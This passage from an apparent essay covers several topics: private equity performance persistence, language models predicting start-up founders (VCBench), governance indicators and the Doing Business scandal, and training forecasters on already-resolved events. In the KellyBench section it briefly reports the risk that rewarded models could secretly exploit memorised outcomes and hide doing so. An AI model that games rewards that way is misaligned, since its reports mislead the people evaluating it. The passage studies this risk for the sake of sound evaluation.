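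The two teams also date fundraising differently. Barber and Yasuda date it from the new fund's first cash flow, so their fundraising events are all successes. For managers who never raised another fund, Brown and colleagues had to assume that the attempt came near the end of the old fund's life, when returns may fall for other reasons. The studies actually conflict over managers with weak reputations who raised money without having sold many of their investments, and neither set of fund-level data is enough to fully settle the question.

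*Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) suggests another explanation, based on data on individual investments. It found that a fund's rank peaks around fundraising because strong early investments gain value well beforehand and weak later ones lose value afterwards. It found no inflated valuations of individual investments. It attributes the pattern to managers taking their time over the first purchases, then coming under pressure to spend the remaining money before asking for more. If so, stricter valuation rules would not solve the problem, because the harm comes from hurried investments.

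### Whether past performance predicts the next fund

Investors pay attention to a manager's last fund because they expect the next one to do similarly well. Harris and colleagues tested this expectation by ranking the previous funds in two ways. The first ranking used each fund's final performance, or its performance at the end of 2020 if it was still active. The second used the figures available shortly before the next fund made its first investment. The table shows the average PME of the next fund, for funds that began after 2000.

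| Rank of the previous fund | Buyout, final figures | Buyout, figures at fundraising | Venture, final figures | Venture, figures at fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.86 | 1.37 |
| Second quarter | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.29 |
| Third quarter | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

Performance persists in both buyout and venture capital funds when measured by final figures. But an investor choosing buyout managers on the figures available at the time would have gained nothing by preferring the top quarter to the bottom. Those figures did help in choosing venture capital managers. The average venture fund in this group had a public market equivalent (PME) of 1.27. Choosing managers from the top quarter by figures at fundraising would have added 0.10 to that, compared with 0.59 for choosing by final figures.

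Only 54% of buyout funds in the top quarter at fundraising finished there, and about 21% of those in the bottom quarter finished in the top half. These changes in rank are enough to explain most of the lost persistence. By final figures, 34% of buyout managers with a top-quarter fund had another one next. If that rate holds only for the 54% of apparent top-quarter funds that finish there, and the others are followed by a top-quarter fund about a fifth of the time, the overall rate drops to about 27%. The actual rate using ranks at fundraising was 24%, and the difference could be chance.

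Harris and colleagues cite evidence that, a few years into a fund's life, reported values are close on average to the present value of the cash that investors later receive. This is consistent with the poor predictions, because valuations can be right on average and still rank funds in the wrong order. Investors need the correct ranking to choose between managers.

Managers also avoid raising money when their figures are bad. Only 10% of the buyout managers who raised a new fund after 2000 had a fund ranked in the bottom quarter at the time. As with drug candidates, this selection makes the score look less informative than it would be across all managers.

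The obvious remedy is to judge managers by the fund before last, because they have sold more of its holdings. Harris and colleagues found that this fund's performance still predicted the performance of venture funds but not of buyout funds. The venture result is fairly good evidence of lasting differences between firms, because funds two apart are less likely to own the same companies than consecutive funds are. But investors who insist on a record would exclude first-time venture funds, which after 2000 had an average PME of 1.45, at least as good as the funds of managers whose records looked best when they were raising money.

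### Language models that pick founders

An AI model can learn from thousands of start-ups at once, while a human manager may see five funds settle in a career. Several research teams have used language models to predict which founders will succeed, mostly with private datasets that others cannot check. *VCBench* is a public test with 9,000 founder profiles, mainly of Americans who started companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile describes the founder's education, jobs and earlier companies, using only information from before the new company began.

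A founder counts as successful if the company was sold or listed at a value above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. The success label is partly another proxy, because a company can raise $500 million without returning any cash to investors. It also does not account for the price an investor paid for the shares. A company sold for $50 million fits neither definition, and leaving out such middling cases would make the test easier than real investing.

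The decisions are old, but some of their outcomes are still unknown. When *VCBench* appeared in September 2025, companies founded in 2018 were less than eight years old. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues acknowledge that companies founded later are more likely to count as failures because they have had less time to succeed.

A language model may also recognise a famous founder and give the right answer without predicting anything. To reduce this risk, *VCBench* removed names, employers, places and dates, replaced universities with their world rankings, and grouped unusual details into broad categories. It then tested whether models could identify 300 of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, identified 77% of them from the original profiles and 15% from the anonymised ones. DeepSeek-R1, without web access, identified 17% and 1.3%.

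The team tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. Precision is the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall is the share of all successful founders that it picked. Successful founders make up 9% of the profiles, so random picks would have a precision of 9%.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% |
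| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-4o did best on the team's combined score, which gives more weight to precision. Its picks succeeded 3.2 times as often as random ones, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture firms. The team warns that this comparison may not hold in the real market, where only 1.9% of start-ups succeed on this scale. At that rate, 7.4% of GPT-4o's picks would still succeed, compared with 5.6% of the venture firms', if it recognised successes and failures as reliably as in the test. A more serious problem is that venture firms can invest only in companies that will accept their money, while the model could pick any founder on the list.

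The models with the highest precision made so few picks that even rare recognition of founders could matter. DeepSeek-V3's detailed results imply that it chose 42 founders out of 9,000 and was right about 24. If it could identify 1.3% of the 810 successful founders, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the test, it would recognize about ten. In a separate check on one part of the data, o3 correctly named 4.3% of a sample of founders, while its predictions had found only 5.9% of the successes there. The team found no explicit identifications in the models' answers and attributes the high precision in that part to founders who had already sold or listed very valuable companies. Recognition is less of a concern for GPT-4o, which found far more of the successes, but its precision was 46% on profiles that hid only the founder's name, and the team suspects that recognition explains most of the difference from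 profiles that hid more.

Removing names also leaves general hindsight in place, because each profile still states the company's industry. The training data of a model trained in 2024 includes information about which industries boomed in the previous decade, which an investor in 2012 did not have. A similar problem arises when models bet on replays of past football matches, because their training data can include what happened later.

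*VCBench* keeps half its profiles private so that future models cannot train on the answers, but they could still learn about the same companies elsewhere. A test free of hindsight would record a model's choices among companies starting now. For founders chosen in October 2026, the eight-year results would be available in late 2034.

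## Laws passed and indicator scores in place of working government in institutional reform

A minister who sets out to make the courts honest will probably leave office long before anyone can tell whether the reform worked, whereas a venture capital manager may see five funds settle in a career. The World Bank's *Conflict, Security, and Development* (2011), that year's World Development Report, estimated that the twenty fastest-reforming countries of the twentieth century took about 20 years to reach a basic standard of bureaucratic quality, 27 years for control of corruption and 41 years for the rule of law.

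Most countries improve more slowly. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) expect Haiti or Liberia to take many decades to reach India's administrative capability and millennia to reach Singapore's. Nobody can forecast that far ahead, so the second figure is mainly a sign that progress has been close to zero.

Brookings' *Governance Matters 2010* (2010) reports more hopeful results. Nearly a third of countries changed significantly within a decade on at least one of six governance indicators, though about half of the changes were for the worse. Some of this may be noise. If the six indicators were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 26% of countries would appear to have changed by chance alone. The actual indicators overlap, so the share expected by chance is lower. Liberia is an example for four of the six indicators, but it was recovering from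 a civil war, and a country can improve quickly after a war and still be decades away from reliable courts.

The small number of countries is as serious a problem as the delay. Each country provides one result, and there are fewer than 200 countries. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation takes 126 results, so a trial of one large reform would need about two-thirds of the world's governments to accept random assignment and then wait a generation.

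Credit assignment is hard too, because governments rarely change one thing at a time. Andrews (2010) studied 31 African governments in *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* and found that better budget systems were associated with economic growth, political stability, revenue from sources other than minerals, and a longer commitment to reform. These conditions tend to occur together, and he does not claim to know what causes what. People also disagree about what counts as success. Norway scored low on multi-year budgeting and internal audit on the scale Andrews used, and defended its practices as suited to its circumstances.

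### Form without function

Aid agencies and finance ministers cannot wait 41 years, so they look at what is available sooner, such as a new procurement law, a new anti-corruption commission, or a country's rise in an international index. They also look at the rating an evaluator gives an aid project when it closes, often after five or six years.

An institution can meet all of these standards without working. Brookings' *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions* describes governments that appoint nominally independent judges while tacitly approving of interference in the courts. Pritchett and colleagues call this isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere, and the resemblance hides that its own do not work.

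The people involved need not be cynical. A project officer has to show results before the money runs out. If a reform fails, an official who copied a respected foreign law is harder to blame than one who tried something unfamiliar.

Pritchett and colleagues also describe "premature load bearing", in which donors and ministers expect far too much of a new system. Suppose a new tax office has forty trained auditors, enough to check a few hundred large companies. If the government makes the office responsible for every business in the country in its first year, the auditors fall behind, businesses discover that nobody checks their returns, and the office loses the political support it needs to grow.

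The theory is hard to test in any single country. Three years after parliament passes a law that nobody follows, an observer cannot easily tell whether the government is pretending to reform or is early in a reform that will take twenty years.

### Budget rules and budget practice

Andrews looked for the gap between form and function across many governments. He used assessments by the Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability programme (PEFA), in which assessors give a government a mark from A to D on 73 aspects of how it handles public money. He converted the marks to numbers, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D. Three people independently sorted 64 of the aspects into rules and practice. A budget calendar counts as a rule, because a government can get a C for having one even if it runs well behind schedule. Forecasting counts as practice, because a C requires officials to produce forecasts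 every year that cover at least the next two years.

| | Rules and procedures | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects assessed | 26 | 38 |
| Average score out of 4 | 2.33 | 1.91 |
| Governments with the lowest mark, average per aspect | 6.6 of 31 | 13.5 of 31 |

Part of this gap comes from the sorting method. An aspect went into the first column if a government could get a C with little change in practice, so low marks were bound to be rarer there. The table is therefore better evidence that governments can earn respectable marks on paper than that they are pretending to reform.

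Comparisons that don't depend on the sorting show the same pattern. Parliaments averaged 2.37 for examining the budget before the year began and 1.68 for examining the audit afterwards. Governments did fairly well at keeping total spending close to the budget, averaging 2.8. But they averaged 1.8 for spending the money on what it was budgeted for, and 16 of the 31 got the lowest mark on that measure. A finance ministry can hold down total spending from the centre, but it needs the cooperation of many other offices to get money budgeted for clinics to the clinics.

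Tasks that a few central officials could handle averaged 2.42, compared with 1.97 for tasks spread across government. This difference is about as large as the one between rules and practice, which may also exist because practice usually involves more people than writing rules does.

In later regressions, Andrews found that practice still lagged after he adjusted for how long each country had been committed to reform. That makes time alone a less likely explanation for the lag, although he compared different countries and did not follow the same ones for decades. Public Finance Focus' *Out of Africa* (2013) lists eight exceptions, including Tanzania, Ethiopia and Mauritius, that carry out their budgets better than they prepare them.

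### The Doing Business index

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank published Doing Business, an index of how easy each country's regulations made it to run a company. The Bank asked local lawyers, architects and other experts about standard cases, such as a company building a warehouse in the main business city. The experts estimated how many procedures and days and how much money the company would need if it followed every rule.

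World Bank's *Dealing with construction permits* (2012) explains that a country's ranking on permits depended on the average of its ranks for procedures, time and cost. A country that came 30th, 90th and 60th on the three would have an average of 60, which the Bank compared with other countries' averages. It combined about ten such topics, including taxes and contract enforcement, into an overall ranking. Later editions scored each measure y by its distance from the best and worst values:

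$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{worst} - y}{\text{worst} - \text{best}}$$

The Democratic Republic of Congo cut its measured time for a construction permit from 248 days to 128 in a single year, according to the World Bank. If the best and worst values were 25 and 375 days, this would raise its score for time from 36 to 71. A government could raise its score this much by changing regulations, even if nobody built a warehouse any sooner.

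The Bank wanted governments to compete and named the top reformers each year. According to Microfinance Gateway's *Doing Business 2007* (2006), the 2007 edition claimed that measurement "inspires competition and reform". Governments responded by setting targets. In 2012 Russia's president ordered a rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and India aimed for the top 50. India's rank for construction permits rose from 181st in the 2018 edition to 27th in the 2020 edition, but the Bank collected its Indian data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so builders elsewhere may have noticed no change.

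The Bank also ran Enterprise Surveys, which ask firms what actually happened to them. *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010) compared the surveys with the index in more than 100 countries. The median official time for a construction permit was 210 days, but firms reported an average of 59. In Ecuador, the official time to start a business was 65 days in the index, while a tenth of surveyed firms got an operating licence within about a day and another tenth waited 60 days or more.

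Some firms evidently had ways around the rules. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared countries where a permit officially took 77 days with countries where it took 601. The extra 524 days added only 2.7 days to the predicted wait of a firm faster than three-quarters of the others, but 130 days to that of a firm slower than nine-tenths of them. Strict rules may therefore hurt mainly the firms without connections, which a single number for each country does not show.

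The difference in levels is not an entirely fair test of the index, because firms that gave up or built illegally never report a waiting time, and many jobs are simpler than a warehouse. Comparing a country with itself over time is a better test, because these problems should matter less. In countries with more than one survey, when the official time fell, the time firms reported was as likely to rise as to fall. A government that had cut its official permit time therefore could not infer that firms were waiting less. Noisy surveys would weaken any real link, but *Deals versus Rules* also found that measures such as Doing Business were virtually uncorrelated with what African firms reported. Firms' employment growth was more closely related to how unevenly officials applied a policy than to how they treated firms on average.

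Disputes about the index were also growing. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues recount in *Doing business in a deals world* that in 2018 an argument over Chile's ranking led the Bank to commission an external audit. In 2020 the Bank suspended publication after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded that staff had altered data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes put China 78th in the 2018 edition instead of 85th, while the Bank was seeking its members' support for more capital. Some of the people the firm criticised rejected its account. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021.

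High stakes had led some Texas schools to remove weak pupils from the count, but here the pressure reached the people who compiled the index. Surveys of firms could have exposed a gap between rules and practice, but they would not have stopped anyone from altering the index.

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for the regulations, for the public services that help firms comply, and for how efficiently the system works in practice, which it measures partly through surveys of firms. The Bank publishes its data and methods in more detail than before and no longer gives each country a single overall rank, so there is less to gain from manipulation. These changes answer much of the criticism from Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett. But rewriting regulations is still the fastest way for a government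 to raise its score for them, and it will take years to learn whether high scores lead to more investment or better jobs.

### Easy targets in World Bank projects

The same problem arises in individual aid projects, where the government helps choose the measure. The World Bank requires every project to have observable targets, which its staff negotiate with officials from the borrowing country. Buch, Buntaine and Parks (2015), in *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, collected about 800 targets for institutions from evaluations of the Bank's environmental projects. They separated targets of form, such as passing a law or setting up a task force, from targets of function, such as reducing pollution or managing forests better.

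They expected poor governments to choose form more often. A government that depends on aid keeps its funding by meeting either kind of target, so it has reason to choose the easier one. A government that doesn't need aid gains little from a new task force, because its voters and investors care about results.

The data fitted this prediction. The probability of a function target was about 20% lower under the cheap loans the Bank reserves for poorer countries than under its ordinary loans. The researchers then tested their four models, without adjusting them, on 454 targets from 79 newer projects. All four did better than guessing, and dependence on aid was among the most useful predictors.

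The result did not change after adjusting for when each country set up its environmental ministry and passed its environmental laws. This suggests that poor countries don't choose form just because they still need to build a ministry. Their governments may also lack the staff and equipment to measure pollution, and this explanation is harder to rule out because two of the four measures of aid dependence were based on national income.

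In early 2013, after the projects had ended, the researchers also searched government websites, news reports and other public sources for the current state of each target, and found it for 347.

| Type of target | Achieved during the project | Still in place afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 76% | 97% |
| Function | 70% | 59% |

Form and function targets look almost equally successful at closing, when evaluators rate a project, and the difference appears only years later. A comparison within projects gave nearly the same result, with form targets having a 96% chance of lasting and function targets 59%, so the difference is not just due to weaker governments choosing different targets. The researchers could not trace more than half of the original targets, and failures may have been harder to find.

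A law stays on the books unless someone repeals it, so the 97% does not show that the laws are enforced. It is more troubling that about two in five improvements in function had disappeared. Agencies rarely discover such losses. Buch and colleagues searched the evaluations of the main donor countries and found only one agency, Japan's, with a programme for monitoring projects after completion.

### What indicators are good for

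Measuring governments is still useful. The PEFA assessments and Enterprise Surveys are themselves indicators, and without them the evidence of a gap between rules and practice would be anecdotal. Buch and colleagues support the push for measurable results and object only to letting borrowers choose targets that are poor measures of performance.

Published scores can also draw attention to neglected problems. A minister may not know that a permit needs thirty signatures until the country ranks near the bottom of a table. The World Bank's *Doing Business 2011* reports that more than 75% of economies had made it easier to start a business since 2003. It also cites a study of company registries in 100 economies over eight years, which found that more new firms registered where registration was efficient.

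That study shows an association, and places with efficient registries may have other advantages. The index also did not cause every reform it recorded. The 2007 edition attributed reforms in Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania to their desire to join the European Union. Still, registering a company is a short transaction involving few officials, so a simpler rule is likely to change what happens in practice. A procurement rule is much less likely to, because hundreds of offices must follow it when nobody is watching. Indicators of rules are probably most useful for reforms like simpler company registration.

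A law may also be useful before anyone follows it. In several of the countries Andrews studied, civic groups used new laws to demand information or monitor spending. In Benin, a local group monitored government contracts after the state introduced rules on competitive bidding.

### Small steps with frequent feedback

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock propose an alternative called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA). Reformers start from a problem that local people care about, not from a model law. Someone with authority allows them to experiment. They try a small change, see what happens within weeks, and adjust. They involve many of the people who must make the reform work, including junior officials outside the capital.

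Suppose clinics in one district keep running out of malaria drugs. A team of nurses, drivers and clerks finds that deliveries wait for a signature at the regional office. They try approving small orders in advance, and each month they count the clinics without drugs. If the number doesn't fall, they look for another cause. The verification delay is a month, so the team would get 240 readings in the 20 years that the fastest reformers took to improve their bureaucracies.

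The evidence for this approach is encouraging but limited. In *Explaining Positive Deviance in Public Sector Reforms in Development*, Andrews examined thirty case studies of successful public sector reforms. Most of the evidence fitted the problem-driven account, although some successes looked more like a strong leader carrying out a ready-made solution. Because the study covered only successes, it cannot show how often the approach fails. The political scientist Dan Honig analysed more than 14,000 aid projects and found that giving field staff more freedom was associated with better results in unpredictable places. But he judged results largely by agencies' ratings of their own projects, which are also an early substitute for eventual outcomes.

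The 2011 World Development Report similarly favours solutions adapted to local conditions, and it describes how China tried out economic reforms gradually. China's growth is consistent with the argument, but China is only one country, and much else was changing there at the time.

The main objection is that fast local feedback may miss slow national effects. The district team could persuade the national warehouse to serve it first, which would improve its monthly count while clinics elsewhere ran out. Counting stocks in neighbouring districts would reveal this, but someone has to think of it and pay for it.

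Reforms whose benefits come late are harder to protect. A new audit office costs money, embarrasses ministers and may recover nothing for years. A team that kept only what worked within three months would close it, just as a manager judged on early employment would have closed California's skills-first training. Reformers can look for early signs, such as whether ministries answer the auditors' letters, but nobody has checked those signs against long-term results.

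Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock set out their approach to institutional reform in 2012. If a country had adopted it that year and improved as quickly as the fastest reformers of the twentieth century, it would have a good bureaucracy by about 2032 and the rule of law by about 2053.

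## Forecasting models trained on events that have already happened

A court reform that begins today may take decades to judge, but most of those that began in the 1970s have succeeded or failed by now. Because the outcomes of such past events are already known, a trainer can use them to teach a forecasting model without waiting. The trainer picks a past date, hides everything published since then from the model, asks it for a forecast and rewards it according to how well the forecast matches what happened.

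### How Foresight Learning works

*Future-as-Label* applies this idea to news with a method called Foresight Learning. Its developers trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as politics, economics and companies.

The developers froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date between July 2024 and January 2025, and an automated pipeline used only those articles to write a question about a later event. Qwen then read articles from before the cutoff, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the resolver. It read later news to establish whether the event had happened. The resolver never saw Qwen's forecasts, so Qwen could not increase its reward by learning to persuade it. The developers dropped questions that the resolver could not settle with confidence. They used only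 events from after the end of Qwen's original training data, so that it could not remember the answers.

The reward is the log score:

$$S = y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores are negative, and better forecasts score closer to zero. The model makes four forecasts for each event, and the advantage of each is its score minus the average of the four. The forecasts in this example are invented:

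| Forecast | Score if it happens | Advantage | Score if it does not | Advantage | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.54 | −2.30 | −1.14 | −0.76 |
| 70% | −0.36 | +0.29 | −1.20 | −0.04 | −0.61 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +0.13 | −0.92 | +0.25 | −0.63 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.96 | −0.22 | +0.94 | −1.19 |

If the event happens, the 90% forecast gets the most credit, even if the evidence justified only 70%. Over many such events, 70% gets the best average score. With a true chance of q, the average score changes with the forecast p at the rate:

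$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is zero only when p equals q, so no other forecast does as well on average. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one lacks this property, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such a reward will make a model overconfident.

DeepSeek-AI also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Foresight Learning omits this step. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* that the division would make the strength of the training signal depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample.

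The 5,120 questions make 160 batches of 32. If the results of each batch had taken two weeks to arrive before the next could start, the waiting alone would have taken about six years.

### How much the forecasts improved

The developers tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened.

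| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, without this training | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

The trained model beat one with seven times as many parameters, although its score before training was barely better than answering 50% every time. The wait for a result ranged from days to several weeks. All the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which has a proprietary tool for producing this kind of training data, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

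Turtel and colleagues, three of them from the same company, later trained a larger model on 7,076 questions with waits of 7 to 90 days. They tried five proper scoring rules in training, and the best resulting Brier score was 0.165, down from 0.186 before training. Training with the log score reduced calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043. The model improved much less at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't, the model gave the first a higher probability 72% of the time before training and 74% to 75% afterwards. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better calibration. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original did.

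No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment, but related methods have also produced gains. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on questions that were still open, using the real results as they arrived, and reported that forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes another model, trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news, that nobody has yet tested in expert tournaments or with real money. It also warns that rewarding a forecast for a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), long training also risks pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

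By September 2026, AI forecasters were generally still less accurate than prediction markets. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on events. They later gave the saved results to four language models, all of which forecast less accurately than the market. Where the gap was large, public information missing from the search results explained nearly three times as much of it as misreading of those results did. Changing the search service affected the Brier score more than changing the model. Better searches might therefore close much of the gap.

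### Models that stop in the past

Replay with an ordinary model can cover only the time since its training data ended. For an outcome that takes ten years, the trainer needs a model with no training data from after 2016.

Telling a current model to ignore the last ten years does not work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models' inability to identify reliably when information became available. Models are often wrong even about their own knowledge cutoffs. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude 3 Opus gave its cutoff as 2021, while its developer gave August 2023.

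Several teams have instead trained models from scratch on old text. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built one for each year from 2013 to 2024. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) built a larger series, PIT, for the same years. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie only on text published before 1931, as described in *Introducing talkie*. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used an earlier cutoff for TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. The table compares these models with two ordinary ones on ARC-Challenge, a test of hard school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

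| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| DatedGPT | 2013 | 1.3 billion | 32.4% |
| PIT-4B | 2024 | 4 billion | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | No limit imposed | 4 billion | 54.9% |

The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little. But an old cutoff does not seem to be the main handicap, because PIT-4B does poorly even with text up to 2024. Across seven tests, the 2013 version of DatedGPT averaged 39.4% and the 2024 version 41.8%. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap between dated and ordinary models to the size of the models and their training data. A well-funded laboratory could probably build a much better 2016 model, but it would have to pay for a new training run for each cutoff date. For a 1913 cutoff, there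 may be too little text, since TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for PIT-4B.

An early cutoff is also hard to enforce. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie, a language model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly identifies the US president in 1936. *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in The Decoder, reports that the same model's output treats a second world war as unlikely and describes steamships in 2026.

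Even a model with no knowledge of events after 2016 would have only one decade of outcomes to learn from. The same pandemic and wars would affect the outcomes it forecast for 2026, so thousands of forecasts would provide far fewer independent results. Only eleven non-overlapping decades have passed since 1913.

### Leaks from later sources

The articles a model reads can also reveal how an event turned out. Trainers often find old articles with a search engine's date filter, but a page can keep its original date after someone updates it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on about 390 settled Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo did worse. One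 question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The results included a page with a 2016 article and a link to news of a launch in December 2023.

Leaks like these make a forecaster look far better than it is. On 93 questions, a model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks. Leaks are also more common for older questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, so the problem would probably be worse in replays of ten-year outcomes.

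Filtering the pages helps but may leave some leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of search results still contained later facts after filtering. If a model reads 50 results per question and leaks occur independently, about half the questions would have at least one leak. *Future-as-Label* excluded articles with missing or unclear dates, but articles can be edited after their publication date. Its untrained models worked under the same restrictions, so leaks alone would explain the improvement only if training taught the model to exploit them. Tao and colleagues avoid later edits by saving search results while the questions are still open, but this works only if someone started saving them years ago.

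Official statistics can also leak later information into a retrospective test, because agencies revise them. A 2026 study in *Nature* reported that an AI system's forecasts of Covid-19 hospital admissions had 11% less error than the combined forecast used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that the AI system had used corrected figures, while the CDC's forecasters had only the first reports. The two were equally accurate where the latest figure had hardly changed, but the AI system had 31% less error where it had changed by a quarter or more. The retrospective test was therefore poor evidence of the system's accuracy, although a revised version of the system later competed in real time in the 2025–26 season and came first for all three diseases it forecast.

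Using only questions that have already been resolved can give away their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a test in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no. Drug development has the same problem. Failures come sooner than approvals, so nearly all the drugs that entered trials in 2020 and had a final result by 2026 are failures. A model trained on them would learn to expect failure. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the questions are selected.

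### Betting on a season that is over

Football betting is unusually well suited to replay because a bet does not change the match, and the final score shows what every available bet would have paid, including the ones the bettor rejected. In *KellyBench*, a test by the company General Reasoning, language models bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026).

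On each of 120 matchdays, the model saw the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, could write or improve a statistical model, and placed at least one bet. It then received the results and new player statistics. The reward was the change in the logarithm of its money, W:

$$r_t = \ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}$$

Over a season these rewards add up to the logarithm of final money divided by starting money. Losing everything gives an infinitely bad score, so the model must limit its stakes. The stake that maximises average growth is the Kelly fraction:

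$$f = \frac{bp - (1-p)}{b}$$

Here b is the profit on each pound staked if the bet wins, and p is the chance of winning. If a bet pays £1.50 profit per pound and the model estimates a 45% chance of winning, it should stake 8.3% of its money. But if the true chance is 38%, it loses an average of 5p per pound staked.

Each model played the season five times. Two people, each with a week to prepare, supplied comparisons.

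| Bettor | Average return | Worst and best runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | −32.9% and +34.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −44.7% and +21.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100% and −14.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% and +33.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100% and −77.7% |
| Human with football modelling experience | +5.1% | One run |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | One run |

Every model lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% explains some of the losses, but the models' probabilities were also worse than the market's. The models often failed to carry out their own plans. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly fraction but never used it, then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. Runs in which the model kept adapting its strategy to new results lost an average of 11%,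 compared with 70% for those that never adapted.

One season is too little to rank the bettors precisely. The successful human made only 39 bets and, by their own probability estimates, had a 38% chance of losing money. Grady and colleagues tested models from early 2026 and did not train any on replayed seasons, so the losses do not show that such training would fail.

The season had finished before the models' training data ended, and GPT-5.4 wrote during one run that it remembered Manchester City beating Burnley 3–0. It followed its statistical model anyway, as its instructions required. Training models on past seasons would make hindsight a bigger problem, because rewarding profits would also reward a model for using such memories and hiding that it had done so. Grady and colleagues plan to switch to live matches if they see signs of this.

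### Results of choices nobody made

Replay works in betting only if the stakes are small, because a large bet would have moved the odds. It is less suited to most of the slow professions, where the purpose of a decision is to change the outcome.

In 2050, a trainer could hide everything after 2026 from a model, ask it whether compound A would help patients, and use the 2037 trial result to reward its answer. But no record would show how patients would have done on compound B, which was never tested. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the everyday example of sending a message to one department, which reveals whether that department was the right one but, if it was wrong, not which other one was right. This training can therefore teach a model to predict what happened after the decisions people made, without teaching it which decisions were best.

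The difference matters even if the forecasts are perfect. Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points, and doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients without recording how sick they are.

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are severely ill | 75% | 25% |
| Survival if severely ill | 50% | 40% |
| Survival if mildly ill | 90% | 80% |
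| Survival overall | 60% | 70% |

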